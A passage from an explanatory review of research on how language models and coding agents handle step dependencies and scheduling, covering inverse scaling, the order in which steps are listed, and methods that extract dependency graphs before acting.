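Zhang and colleagues report how often each type of error occurred, which allows an estimate of why plans failed. Of every 100 direct plans, about 39 were correct and another 39 had missing or badly formed output. Of the remaining 22 or so, at most four left out a dependency or got a duration wrong, so at least 18 listed every required dependency and duration correctly but still gave the wrong finishing time. False dependencies probably explain few of these errors, since about 99.6% of the dependencies in usable answers were real.

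As the number of steps grew, unusable outputs replaced miscalculation as the main cause of failure. At 15 steps, only 1% of Gemini 3 Flash's outputs were unusable, but it was right 22% of the time, so most of its errors must have been miscalculations. At 100 steps, 77% of its outputs were unusable.

A breakfast task from AsyncHow shows that a model can list the right dependencies and still miscalculate. The cook can't pour the eggs until the pan is hot and buttered at 310 seconds and the eggs are whisked at 360 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash listed both dependencies but calculated as if pouring could start at 310, and answered 930 seconds instead of 980. If it had treated the task as a chain, it would have answered 1,290. In another task, GPT-5-mini listed every dependency correctly but converted 90 days as if they were 90 hours.

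#### Keeping track of the kitchen

Zhang and colleagues also tested the four models on Robotouille, having them write each plan in advance. With direct planning, the models solved none of the tasks. Plans often failed at the first or second action, for example because the model hadn't moved the robot to the table it was supposed to use. Those plans would have failed even if no steps had needed to run in parallel.

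They then built a simpler kitchen, Robo Challenge, which leaves out the robot's movements but keeps limits on the equipment. Direct planning solved 39.8% of its 140 tasks, and the solver method solved 98.8%. In a typical mistake, Gemini 3 Flash started frying a potato after three seconds without accounting for the fish, which occupied the only fryer until the eighth second. The potato didn't depend on the fish, so either could have gone first.

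When new orders arrived during cooking, success fell to 23.9% for direct planning and 46.1% with the solver. For each new order, the models had to write a new scheduling problem that accounted for everything finished or under way, and they often got this wrong. In one case, GPT-5-mini included the requirement that the potato finish boiling before being mashed, but referred to the boiling as a step in the new schedule, which it wasn't. Zhang and colleagues then had the models write only what the new order changed, while a program kept track of the rest, and success with the solver rose to 84.5%.

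### Coding agents that divide the work

Coding agents face a similar choice when dividing a large job. The main agent can start sub-agents, which are copies of itself that each work on part of the job. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps by running three agents (Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code) on each of 354 programming tasks twice, once with sub-agents allowed and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs.

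Allowing sub-agents had mixed effects on success. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes in existing software, Claude Code's success rate fell from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code's from 77% to 59%, while Codex's stayed at 71%. On LoopsBench, whose 28 sampled tasks are much longer, Claude Code solved six instead of two and Codex seven instead of six. Across all tasks, the change in success rate ranged from a fall of 11.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.3, depending on the agent, and only the falls for Claude Code and Kimi Code were statistically significant.

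Running steps in parallel usually did not save time. Runs with sub-agents took longer on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark, and they used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), depending on the agent. Of the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without sub-agents, the run with sub-agents was faster in 102. Sub-agents could save a lot of time when the parts of a task were independent. For one Python package, Kimi Code had eight sub-agents prepare supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the central algorithm, which cut the time from 734 seconds to 468.

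Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs that allowed sub-agents and found 804 coordination problems in 650 of them. The table regroups their 28 problem types by how they relate to dependencies.

| Problem | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Time or budget ran out because of too many, too large or badly timed assignments | 299 | 37.2% |
| Agents changed the same files or environment without coordinating | 267 | 33.2% |
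| Work had no owner, or agents lost information, results or progress | 146 | 18.2% |
| Agents waited without need or did the critical work in sequence | 59 | 7.3% |
| The main agent went ahead without work it needed, or changed the result after checking it | 33 | 4.1% |

The 59 cases of needless waiting are the closest to false dependencies. In one, Kimi Code had to rebuild a program that highlights log files. It started 17 sub-agents to investigate how the original behaved and waited for all their reports before writing anything. It ran out of time while still planning the implementation, and the result passed none of the 785 tests.

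Missed dependencies are more common if the count includes the 267 conflicts over shared files and settings. Two steps need an order when one destroys something the other relies on, as in the partial-order planning that Minton and colleagues describe. For example, two of Claude Code's sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their own tests, so one of them went on working with the other's files. The description of the job would not have revealed this dependency, because it arose only when both sub-agents chose the same folder name.

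These counts show how often each problem occurred, not how often it made a run fail. Some of the affected runs passed every test.

### Order of telling or bookkeeping

None of these five studies gave models the same task in both a workable order and a shuffled one, so we can't tell from them what share of the failures came from the order of telling. Lin and colleagues shuffled steps only to collect the dependencies. In AsyncPlan-XXL the listed order is often unworkable, because it comes from a random graph. One chocolate cake recipe lists whisking the flour as step 1 and sifting it as step 3, although the sifting has to come first. Models still got 96% of the five-step tasks right, so they can't usually have been following the listed order.

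The individual mistakes give some indication. The table sorts some of the clearest ones.

| Mistake | Kind | Could the order of telling explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model makes step 2 wait for step 3 (Lin and colleagues) | false dependency | no, the list has them the other way round |
| GPT-4o heats the oil before preparing the ingredients (Wu and colleagues) | missed time limit | no, it was departing from the list to save time |
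| Gemini 3 Flash pours the eggs 50 seconds early (Zhang and colleagues) | arithmetic slip | no, a chain would give a much longer time |
| Gemini 3 Flash puts a potato in an occupied fryer (Zhang and colleagues) | lost track of state | no, the order of the two didn't matter |
| GPT-5-mini makes the cake wait for the oven and the greased pans (Zhang and colleagues) | false dependency | possibly |

The last mistake happened when GPT-5-mini translated the cake recipe into PDDL. The final step is to mix the wet ingredients and bake. In the random graph, this step depends only on whisking the flour, but GPT-5-mini also made it wait for the oven to heat and the pans to be greased. This raised the finishing time from 53 minutes to 62. Both extra steps come earlier in the list, so the order of telling could explain the mistake. But the added dependencies also make sense in real baking, and the random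 graph looks wrong. In a similar case, a porridge recipe requires whisking the grains before measuring them. GPT-5-mini kept that rule but also required measuring before whisking, which matches both the list and common sense but made the plan impossible.

The main rival explanation is that long plans make a model keep track of too many finishing times, pieces of equipment and half-done jobs at once, so it may lose track of them even if it has correctly identified which steps depend on which. If so, accuracy should fall steeply as plans get longer, and in direct planning it fell from 96% to 5%. Accuracy should also recover when a program does the tracking, as it did with the solver. The most direct evidence is the test with new orders, where DeepSeek's success rate with the solver rose from 3.6% to 83.6% once it no longer had to track what was finished and what was under way.

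Bookkeeping is by far the better explanation for the failures in these five studies. It explains even the failures where there was no list to follow, including the occupied stoves in Robotouille. When Lin and colleagues replaced the everyday tasks with bare graphs and numbers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still did worse as the graphs grew.

The order of telling could still mislead a model that has to infer dependencies. AsyncHow and AsyncPlan-XXL don't test this, because they state every dependency. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with those on recipes, where models had to decide whether one step needed another and too often answered that it did. Recipe2Plan is the only one of the five in which models had to infer dependencies from an ordered list, and it pushed them to overlap as much work as possible. A model without that pressure might well make the opposite mistake and keep independent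 steps in sequence.

The two explanations could also combine. A model that fails to keep track of a long plan may follow the order of the list instead, because the next line is the easiest step to choose. In that case, the order of telling would matter most in long plans, where these studies found the most failures.

If a model treated the steps as a chain, its answer would be the sum of all the durations, so this error would be easy to spot in existing data. In AsyncPlan-XXL, that sum is about 1.3 times the shortest time for tasks of 5 steps and three times for tasks of 100. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often models gave it. They have released the graphs behind their tasks, so an experimenter could also write each task in two versions, one with the steps in a workable order and one with them shuffled, and leave out the stated dependencies wherever common sense can supply them. If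 models struggle only with bookkeeping, they should find short tasks easy in either order. If they also assume that each step depends on the one listed before it, their finishing times should be too long even for short tasks in a workable order.

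## Whether larger models and longer reasoning make the error worse

Newer and stronger models did better on most of the tests described so far. Zhou and colleagues also found that models that follow the order of a problem less strictly rank higher on a public leaderboard, with a correlation of 0.87 for coding. Larger models could still make the error more often, because a model can improve on average while getting worse at one kind of question. When performance falls as models grow or receive more computation, researchers call it inverse scaling.

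### How a larger model can do worse

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a contest they ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants had to send at least 300 examples, along with the scores of GPT-3 models of several sizes. McKenzie and colleagues then tested other series of models, some of them private, so that nobody could pick examples to suit the quirks of one series. A test with wrong labels would almost certainly show the same pattern, since better models would disagree with the labels more often, so they also had people answer a sample from each winning task. People agreed with at least 98% of the labels in the 11 winning tasks.

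These tasks suggested four possible causes. Larger models sometimes relied more on memorized text than on the prompt. When a prompt redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, they became more likely to answer 3. They could also copy mistakes that are common in human writing, follow worked examples that were correct but misleading, or solve a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one.

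In one question, the model must complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models could barely handle the format, so their answers were close to random. Larger models could identify a beagle as a dog but failed to account for the "not", so they did worse than chance. A still more capable model would account for the "not", and its score would rise again.

Following the order of a list could also be a distractor task, because it is easier than working out what each step needs. Suppose a model reads one of the two versions of the server migration message and has to identify which must come first, building the new server or switching traffic to it. In an idealized case, it would score as follows.

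| What the model can do | Message mentions the build first | Message mentions the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither follow the list nor infer dependencies | 50% | 50% |
| Follow the list only | 100% | 0% |
| Infer dependencies | 100% | 100% |

Following the list is worse than guessing only in the last column, so a test can reveal this kind of inverse scaling only if the listed order is misleading. The test must also use a question that guessing often gets right. If the model had to order all six steps, a guess would be valid only 10 times in 720, and following a misleading list could hardly lower that score.

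Scores that fall as models grow can recover in still larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's 11 winning tasks. The largest PaLM model had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Scores still fell steadily with model size on only four tasks. On six others they fell and then rose, and on one they rose throughout. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the four still showed a steady decline. The recovery was often incomplete, though, with the largest model scoring about the same as the smallest or worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that the largest models could ignore the distractor task, but they didn't test this explanation.

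### Learning causes from statements about time

The stories told backwards were in the model's context when it answered. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) instead tested what models infer from statements seen in training, and whether larger models do so more reliably.

Joshi and colleagues used 100 invented events with names like "event67", so that models couldn't rely on remembered facts. A program set which events caused which and generated 40,000 short groups of statements about time, such as "event67 occurred prior to event71". Causes always came before their effects, but no statement mentioned causation. The researchers then fine-tuned (continued training) Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on 36,000 of these groups.

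The test offered three options for each pair of events: X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither causes the other. Each option was a sentence that ended in an event, such as "event67 causally affects event71". The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the final event number given the rest of the sentence, rather than having the model write an answer. They averaged over several phrasings and took the most probable option as the model's answer. In every pair used to test for causes, X caused Y.

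The table shows how often the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), chose "X causes Y". Random guessing would choose it 33.3% of the time.

| Wording in training | Test wording like "X causes Y" | Test wording like "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The two training sentences mean the same thing, and so do the two test sentences. Yet the model was almost always right when the test mentioned the events in the same order as the training text, and almost always wrong otherwise. Joshi and colleagues call this a position heuristic.

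The error may come from something simpler than a belief that whatever comes first is the cause. When the researchers replaced the causal sentences with ones such as "X is related to Y", the results were nearly the same: 98.14% and 0.92% after training on "X preceded Y", and 0% and 100% after training on "Y followed X". The model had apparently learned which event number tends to follow which. When the researchers mixed the wordings in the test, the model trained on "X preceded Y" chose "X causes Y" only 23.14% of the time. A model that took the first event for the cause should have kept choosing that sentence. The experiment therefore shows that the model ignored what the sentences meant, but it is weaker evidence that the model took the first event for the cause.

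Joshi and colleagues think ordinary training text encourages the habit. They started from 40 familiar causal links, such as smoking and cancer, and searched a large public collection of text for places where the two words appear close together. The cause came first 60.77% of the time, well below the 95% assumed in the earlier calculation about instructions. If a reader thought either direction equally likely, seeing one event mentioned first would raise the odds that it was the cause to only about 1.5 to 1.

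The larger Llama 2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, also learned only the position of the events. Varying the training text helped far more than increasing model size, since putting even 10% of the statements in the other order greatly reduced the effect.

#### The post hoc fallacy

Joshi and colleagues then mixed the two orders throughout the training text, so position no longer gave any information. The 7-billion-parameter model then learned something from the statements about time. It correctly ruled out the later event as the cause of the earlier one in 76.85% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

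But the models also tended to infer that the earlier event had caused the later one, which is the post hoc fallacy. Models of all three sizes did this more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the rate rose with size. This is the clearest inverse scaling among the studies of order and cause described here.

The case is less clear than it looks, partly because 33.3% is too low a baseline. A careful reader who knows that X came first can rule out "Y causes X", and would choose "X causes Y" half the time when guessing between the other two options. In a separate test with only two options, the smallest model preferred "X causes Y" to "X does not cause Y" in 71.29% of cases. That is well above 50%, so the fallacy seems real, but this test doesn't show whether it grows with model size.

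The other reason is that X did cause Y in all the test pairs. Saying so counted as correct in the test of position but as an error here, because time order alone can't justify it. But the program built each group of statements from a few causal chains, so linked events probably appeared together more often than unlinked ones. A larger model might have detected this pattern, in which case some of the extra "errors" would be reasonable inferences. Pairs in which X came first without causing Y would make a better test.

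Fine-tuning also provided a partial remedy when Joshi and colleagues added explicit statements about some pairs to the training text, such as "event10 can cause event12" or "event6 does not cause event8". On pairs without such statements, the model then answered "neither" more often than "X causes Y". It had learned that time order doesn't prove cause. However, these pairs were causally linked too, so the more cautious answer was still wrong. An agent with the same habit would assume fewer false dependencies but might miss more real ones, which is usually the more serious mistake.

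The study covers three sizes of one old model family. The models were trained on tens of thousands of statements and did not have to plan or act in the experiment, whereas an agent reads one description of a job and has to act on it.

### Larger models on ordinary procedures

Results on everyday tasks mostly suggest the opposite. *StepBench* uses 6,885 procedures from wikiHow. The table shows results on four of its tests for Qwen3 models without extended reasoning. In the first, the model puts shuffled steps back in their original order. In the second, it writes a whole plan from the goal alone, and a separate model checks the plan for any mistake serious enough to prevent success. In the third, it finds a step that doesn't belong, and in the fourth, it chooses a missing step from four options.

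| Model size (parameters) | Shuffled steps restored | Full plans valid | Wrong step found | Missing step chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.0% | 11.2% | 49.7% | 28.2% |
| 8 billion | 39.8% | 55.0% | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| 14 billion | 45.3% | 66.2% | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| 32 billion | 48.6% | 73.8% | 57.3% | 30.5% |

The rise from 11.2% to 73.8% on full plans exaggerates the effect of size. An updated version of the 4-billion-parameter model, trained differently but no larger, produced valid plans 57.3% of the time. It restored slightly fewer shuffled procedures than the original (35.2%), so its large gain on full plans didn't come from getting better at ordering steps. The judging model also makes mistakes. It agreed with most human annotators on 82.5% of plans.

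The best model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, restored only 63.0% of the shuffled procedures. Its success rate fell from 86.8% for procedures with two steps to 33.1% for those with nine or more. Longer procedures usually have more valid orderings, but the scoring accepts only the original one, which may explain part of the drop.

The reordering scores don't suggest that larger models stick more closely to the order they are given, because a model that returned the shuffled list unchanged would rarely be right. But the task asks for a new order, so it gives a model little reason to keep the old one. Larger models probably do better here because they have learned more about how such tasks usually go.

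A few earlier studies compare models of different sizes on tasks where order could mislead. In Roccabruna and colleagues' study, the gap between "before" and "after" scores was wider for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 72 billion, but the two come from different makers, so they differ in more than size. Jaffe and colleagues made three comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The larger model was always better at following jumps through a list of questions, but the jumps reduced its score by a slightly greater proportion. The larger models kept 25%, 18% and 6% of their scores on lists without jumps, compared with 28%, 24% and 7% for the smaller models.

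Larger models can do worse than smaller ones on particular kinds of question, even when they do better overall. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models that answer questions about images, always within the same family and with extended reasoning turned off. They counted inverse scaling when a smaller model got at least five more questions in a category right than a larger one, which happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). One Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 84% of a set of jigsaw questions, while a version with 30 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active at a time, solved 60%.

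Only 133 of the 375 cases would be statistically significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. In 87% of the affected combinations of model family and category, accuracy moved up and down with size rather than falling steadily. A trend across only three sizes, as in the Llama 2 experiment, is therefore an unreliable guide to what a larger model would do.

### Reasoning for longer

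Besides being larger, a reasoning model can use more computation by writing more intermediate text before it answers. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which this extra reasoning lowers accuracy.

In one set of tasks, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Another set uses irrelevant Python code instead. Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning either by asking the model to use a particular amount or by letting it choose, then ranking five answers to each question by length.

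Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% on the probability version, and to about 80% on the Python version when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. The model often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details in its written reasoning. OpenAI's o3 varied less in accuracy on the probability version, and it improved on the Python version when asked to reason for longer.

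DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on the probability version with five distractors, but only when the researchers did not set the length of its reasoning. Difficulty with a problem may lead to both longer reasoning and wrong answers, so the length may not be the cause. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell even when the researchers set the length, which is better evidence that length itself did harm.

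Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated most strongly with the real grades (0.73). As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predicted grades poorly. Several other models showed no clear trend. Including the habits and grades of 8 or 16 other students in the prompt largely corrected this.

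Like the sleep data, the order of a list looks relevant and is always available. A model that keeps thinking about two independent steps might eventually invent a reason why one has to come first. GPT-4o's answers about recipes fit this to some extent, since it recognized fewer independent pairs when it reasoned before answering than when it answered first and then explained. But it still did better when it reasoned first than when it gave only an answer.

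Other evidence on order and reasoning is more favourable. GPT-5 Thinking, for example, coped with stories told backwards. In *StepBench*, extended reasoning slightly raised the score of the largest Qwen3 model, by 1.0 point on shuffled steps and 1.9 points on full plans.

The effect of longer reasoning also can't be inferred from results about model size. When Gema and colleagues gave reasoning models the winning tasks from the 2022 contest, longer reasoning hardly lowered their scores, so the mistakes that came with larger models were evidently different from those that came with longer reasoning.

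### When the prompt decides which model wins

Whether larger models do worse than smaller ones can depend on how a prompt asks for the answer. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 questions from five standard collections. On 115 questions, or 7.7%, small models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than large ones with at least 70 billion. Hakim suspected that the large models made errors because they wrote too much.

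To test this, Hakim gave the 115 questions to three small and four large models and told them to keep their answers short, for example under 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. The gap between them shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. On two of the five collections it reversed:

| Collection | Small models' lead, ordinary prompt | Small models' lead, brief answers |
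|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
| MMLU-STEM (science) | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |

These figures probably overstate the benefit of brevity. Hakim chose the questions because small models had beaten large ones on them, and some of those wins must have been luck, so almost any change of prompt would probably have narrowed the gap somewhat. Hakim also picked large models that were especially prone to long answers, and calls the reduction an upper bound. Brevity didn't help on BoolQ, where the model has to combine information from several sentences, as a planner often does.

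Results on the recipe questions that Lal and colleagues used show a similar interaction, but with the opposite remedy. When models gave only an answer, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same overall as their smaller versions but recognized slightly fewer independent pairs. That difference alone would suggest that larger models assume more false dependencies. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, the larger models' overall scores were clearly higher than those of the smaller versions.

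Shorter answers helped large models on one set of questions, and a prompt that asked for more text helped them on another. A trend measured with a single prompt may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the size of the model. An experiment to test whether larger models rely more on the order of telling would have to vary both the prompt and the model size.

### What is known about agents

No study of agents seems to have given models of several sizes the same job in both a workable and a misleading order. The claim that the order of telling more easily misleads agents built on larger models is therefore inferred from the Llama 2 experiment and the general pattern of results on distractor tasks. The results on recipes and procedures give it little support.

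However, agents do fail at easier tasks. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six models in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent picks each action from a list. Some tasks had two parts that could be done in either order, such as putting two pencils in a drawer. In others the order mattered, as in "put a heated mug on the side table", where the agent has to heat the mug first. One model, JEV, completed 70.8% of the tasks that could be done in either order and 14.7% of those where the order mattered.

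Liu and colleagues then collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination, holding an object that it had not yet cleaned, heated or cooled. JEV assigned a 63.8% probability to putting the object down at once and 14.6% to actions towards the step that had to come first. When the goal said only to heat the mug, without mentioning the table, the probability of those actions rose to 77.6%. The other five models shifted in the same direction. The models could identify the necessary step, but the chance to complete another part of the goal in one move made them less likely to choose it.

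A reminder to consider dependencies changed success rates by only −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. Adding an example about a mug helped some models, raising one from 41.7% to 58.3%, but lowered the best model's score from 89.7% to 85.3%. These 2026 models show the pattern that a distractor task should produce, but the distraction was an easy action rather than a misleading list, and the study doesn't compare model sizes.

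The order of a list can also strongly influence an agent's choice when nothing else determines it. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave customer-service agents lists of a customer's orders or reservations and recorded which entry they opened first. Reversing the list made the agents less likely to start with the entry that had originally been first, by 63 to 98 percentage points depending on the model and the type of task. Either entry was a reasonable place to start, so this was not a mistake. When the instructions named an entry to open first, the agents almost always complied, in either list order. That is reassuring for operators who state their priorities, but it doesn't show what an agent would do if it had to work out the right order itself.

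A more capable model might follow a misleading order more closely because it is better at following instructions. *From Plan to Action* (2026) gave coding agents a plan that put fixing a bug before writing a test to reproduce it. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the fix, as the plan required, while the much smaller Devstral-small kept reproducing the bug first. However, the two models differ in much more than size, and a model can follow a plan without inferring that its steps depend on one another.

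## Writing the dependency graph down before acting

Most agents choose one action at a time, reading the result of each before choosing the next. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, sorted 70 open-source agent projects by design and found that 42 worked this way. Such an agent never has to state which steps depend on which, so nobody can check its assumptions about dependencies before it acts.

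The model can instead write the dependency graph first. This helped models calculate finishing times and, less consistently, trace causes in stories. An agent can then pass the graph to a program that schedules each step.

### A planner and a scheduler

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024) describes LLMCompiler, an early system of this kind, tested in late 2023. One example asks how much Microsoft's market value would have to grow to exceed Apple's. A language model, the planner, writes a numbered list of tasks: search for Microsoft's value, search for Apple's value, and do a calculation with $1 and $2, which are placeholders for the results of tasks 1 and 2. A simple program then starts each task as soon as it can fill the task's placeholders. The searches have none, so both begin at once, and the calculation starts when they finish. The program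 doesn't have to consult the model between steps unless the plan needs revising.

For the server migration, the planner might write this list:

| Task | Call | Can start at minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | export the customer database | 0 |
| 2 | draft the notice | 0 |
| 3 | build the server | 0 |
| 4 | import $1 into $3 | 40 |
| 5 | switch traffic to the server loaded in $4 | 65 |
| 6 | send $2 | 20 |

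The first five tasks run correctly, but the notice telling customers that the move is complete would go out at minute 20, 50 minutes too early. Sending the notice uses nothing that the switch returns, so task 6 has no natural place for a $5. Placeholders suit steps that use each other's results, but they make it easy to leave out a dependency on a step that matters only for its effect on the world.

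The table compares LLMCompiler, using GPT models, with ReAct, a standard method that takes one action at a time.

| Test | ReAct, seconds | LLMCompiler, seconds | Cost reduction | Accuracy, ReAct | Accuracy, LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (compare two things) | 7.1 | 4.0 | 3.4 times | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| Movie recommendation | 20.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 times | 72.5% | 77.1% |
| ParallelQA (search, then calculate) | 35.9 | 16.7 | 4.7 times | 89.1% | 89.4% |

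The improvement on movies probably has little to do with dependencies. ReAct often answered before it had looked up all eight films, even with a prompt meant to prevent this. Much of the time saved came from making several calls at once. OpenAI's feature for parallel calls, released that same month, took 7.4 seconds on the movie questions and 19.3 on ParallelQA.

These tests made the graph easy to write. Every HotpotQA question needs two independent searches and every movie question needs eight, and the planner had worked examples to copy. The questions also don't list any steps, so the planner couldn't mistake the order of telling for a dependency.

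### Getting the graph out of a description

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used longer descriptions in *Plan-over-Graph*. They generated random graphs and had a model turn them into 200 realistic tasks, such as a building project in which getting from the "Infrastructure" area to the "Bridge" area takes three days. Several routes may lead to the goal, so a plan can skip some steps, and the best plan is the fastest. The planning model first extracts the graph from the text and then plans on it.

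| Method | Plans that reach the goal | Best possible plans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the text | 89.5% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graph first | 93.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from the text | 19.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graph first | 38.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graph first, trained planner | 83.0% | 72.5% |

Extracting the graph helped both models, but training helped Llama far more. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 12,000 abstract graphs with known solutions, which taught it to plan on a graph but not to extract one.

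Unlike LLMCompiler, this method leaves the scheduling to the model. When the researchers supplied correct abstract graphs, 44.0% of GPT-4o's plans still failed because a step began before the steps it needed were done. For Llama, the figure was 30.1% before training and 4.8% afterwards. A program that holds each step until its prerequisites in the graph are done can't make this mistake, which is a good reason to let a program do the scheduling.

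### Errors that pass into the graph

A scheduler is only as good as the graph it receives, and the model that reads the prose also writes that graph. If the model reads the steps in the migration message as a chain, it will write down a chain, and the scheduler will run the steps one after another, taking 125 minutes.

Extraction was the weak part of Plan-over-Graph. Only 15% of the extracted graphs matched the originals exactly, although the others were 82% similar on average. Zhang and colleagues think these errors had little effect, which is plausible for their tasks because a plan uses only part of the graph and errors elsewhere do no harm. The migration needs all six steps, so an error in its graph is more likely to affect the plan. Their task descriptions also stated every rule, whereas the model has to infer the dependencies from the migration message. Lal and colleagues' recipe questions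 required that kind of inference, and most models called too many steps dependent.

LLMCompiler's record looks better, but it counts only wrong answers, so it can't show false dependencies, which would have made a run slower without changing the answer. Kim and colleagues blamed the planner for only three of the 36 wrong answers on ParallelQA, typically because a task received the wrong placeholder.

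#### What checks during the run can catch

Wei explains why one of the two kinds of error is much easier to notice than the other. In Graph Harness, the system Wei proposes, the graph stays fixed while a plan runs, and each step has a contract that specifies what it must produce. One example is a bug fix in which the agent searches for two files, reads both and then analyses them.

Suppose the planner leaves out the analysis's dependency on the first file. The analysis starts too early, gets incomplete input and fails its contract. The system then retries the step, repairs part of the plan or, as a last resort, has the planner write a new one. If the planner instead makes the second search wait unnecessarily for the first, every step still gets what it needs and passes its check. The only effect is that the second search starts late, and nothing in the run shows that it could have started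 sooner.

Checks will not catch every missing dependency either. A command that moves traffic to a server with an empty database will succeed, and a contract will detect the problem only if someone thought to require customer records. The premature notice would pass any check of its wording, and nobody can unsend it. Wei does propose stricter scheduling for steps with lasting effects, such as deletions and outside notifications, which would limit such damage.

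Wei proves some properties of the system, including that its runs eventually end, and outlines experiments with seven groups, but has not built the system or run the experiments. The bug-fix example, in which 11 turns shrink to 6 rounds, was worked out by hand and assumes a perfect planner. It also seems to miss a dependency, since it applies two alternative patches at the same time. If both patches edit the same file, they could interfere with each other, as the coding sub-agents did when they shared a folder.

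One easy precaution would be to have the model extract the graph from several reordered versions of the same message. Any arrows that change with the order of the sentences would be worth rechecking. Lin and colleagues similarly shuffled steps when they built AsyncHow, but none of the studies in this section tested this precaution for agents.

### Learning the graph from past runs

If an agent has done a job many times, the records of those runs offer another way to find the job's dependencies. In *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, Li and colleagues treat each successful run as a valid ordering of a hidden partial order, with occasional errors in the record. Their method, BPOP, looks for the partial order that best explains all the records together.

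Take only the first four steps of the migration: A (export), B (draft), C (build) and D (import, which needs A and C). Suppose there are three records:

| Record | Order |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | C, A, B, D |
| 3 | A, C, B, D |

A comes before C in two records and after it in the third, so neither can depend on the other unless a record is wrong. The same is true of B and C. The other two free pairs, A with B and B with D, appear in the same order in every record, so they still look like dependencies. The records therefore reveal two of the four free pairs, which Li and colleagues would call a coverage of 0.5. Two more records, one with the notice drafted first and one with it drafted last, would reveal the other two pairs.

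BPOP turns this reasoning into probabilities. At each point in a run, some steps are ready because everything they need is done. The probability that the agent picks step a next is

P(a) = (1 − ε) × w(a) / (sum of w over all ready steps) + ε / r

where r is the number of steps left and ε is a small allowance for errors. The weight w(a) is (1 + s)^β, where s is the number of remaining steps that depend on a, so the formula favours steps that hold up a lot of other work. If a is not ready, the first term is zero. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the agent starts with A or C about 40% of the time each and with B about 20%.

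With these values, the three records favour the true graph over the chain A, B, C, D by nearly 300 to 1, because records 2 and 3 would have to be errors if the chain were correct. But a graph that adds the two false dependencies fits the records about 15 times better than the true one, since no record contradicts those dependencies.

Now suppose all three records list the steps in the order A, B, C, D. No pair appears in both orders, so we can't tell from the records whether the order is a habit or a requirement. They fit a chain, the true graph, or a graph with no arrows. The formula would favour the chain over the true graph by about 400 to 1, because it assumes that the agent chooses partly at random among ready steps, which would make three identical orders unlikely under the true graph. But an agent that always works in the same order out of habit would produce the same records.

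Li and colleagues call this mistake false causality. To avoid it, they collect records from several models and stop when new records no longer show any pair of steps in a new order. The order of telling could defeat this precaution. If every model receives the same numbered list and follows it, the records will agree, collection will stop early, and BPOP will learn the list's order as if each step depended on the ones before it.

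#### Accuracy and savings

BPOP starts with a candidate graph and makes about a million small changes, mostly keeping those that fit the records better. It then includes a dependency if at least a third of the sampled graphs contain it. The threshold is low to avoid missing dependencies.

Li and colleagues tested the method on six cloud set-ups of 5 to 12 steps, for which cloud architects had drawn the correct graphs. With full coverage, BPOP's F1 score for arrows was 0.95, compared with 0.60 for the strongest older method in that comparison. In the runs used to test execution, the F1 fell from 0.87 when the records revealed 90% of the free pairs to 0.41 when they revealed 80%.

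On a larger, 41-step scientific workflow, BPOP found 44 of the 48 true arrows and added 20 false ones. It needed 19 records to reach 95% coverage, but Li and colleagues generated the records and kept only those that revealed something new, so ordinary logs would probably have to be longer.

They also had an agent carry out one task for each cloud set-up, with and without the learned graph.

| Who decides the next step | Tasks completed | Total time | Tokens |
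|---|---|---|---|
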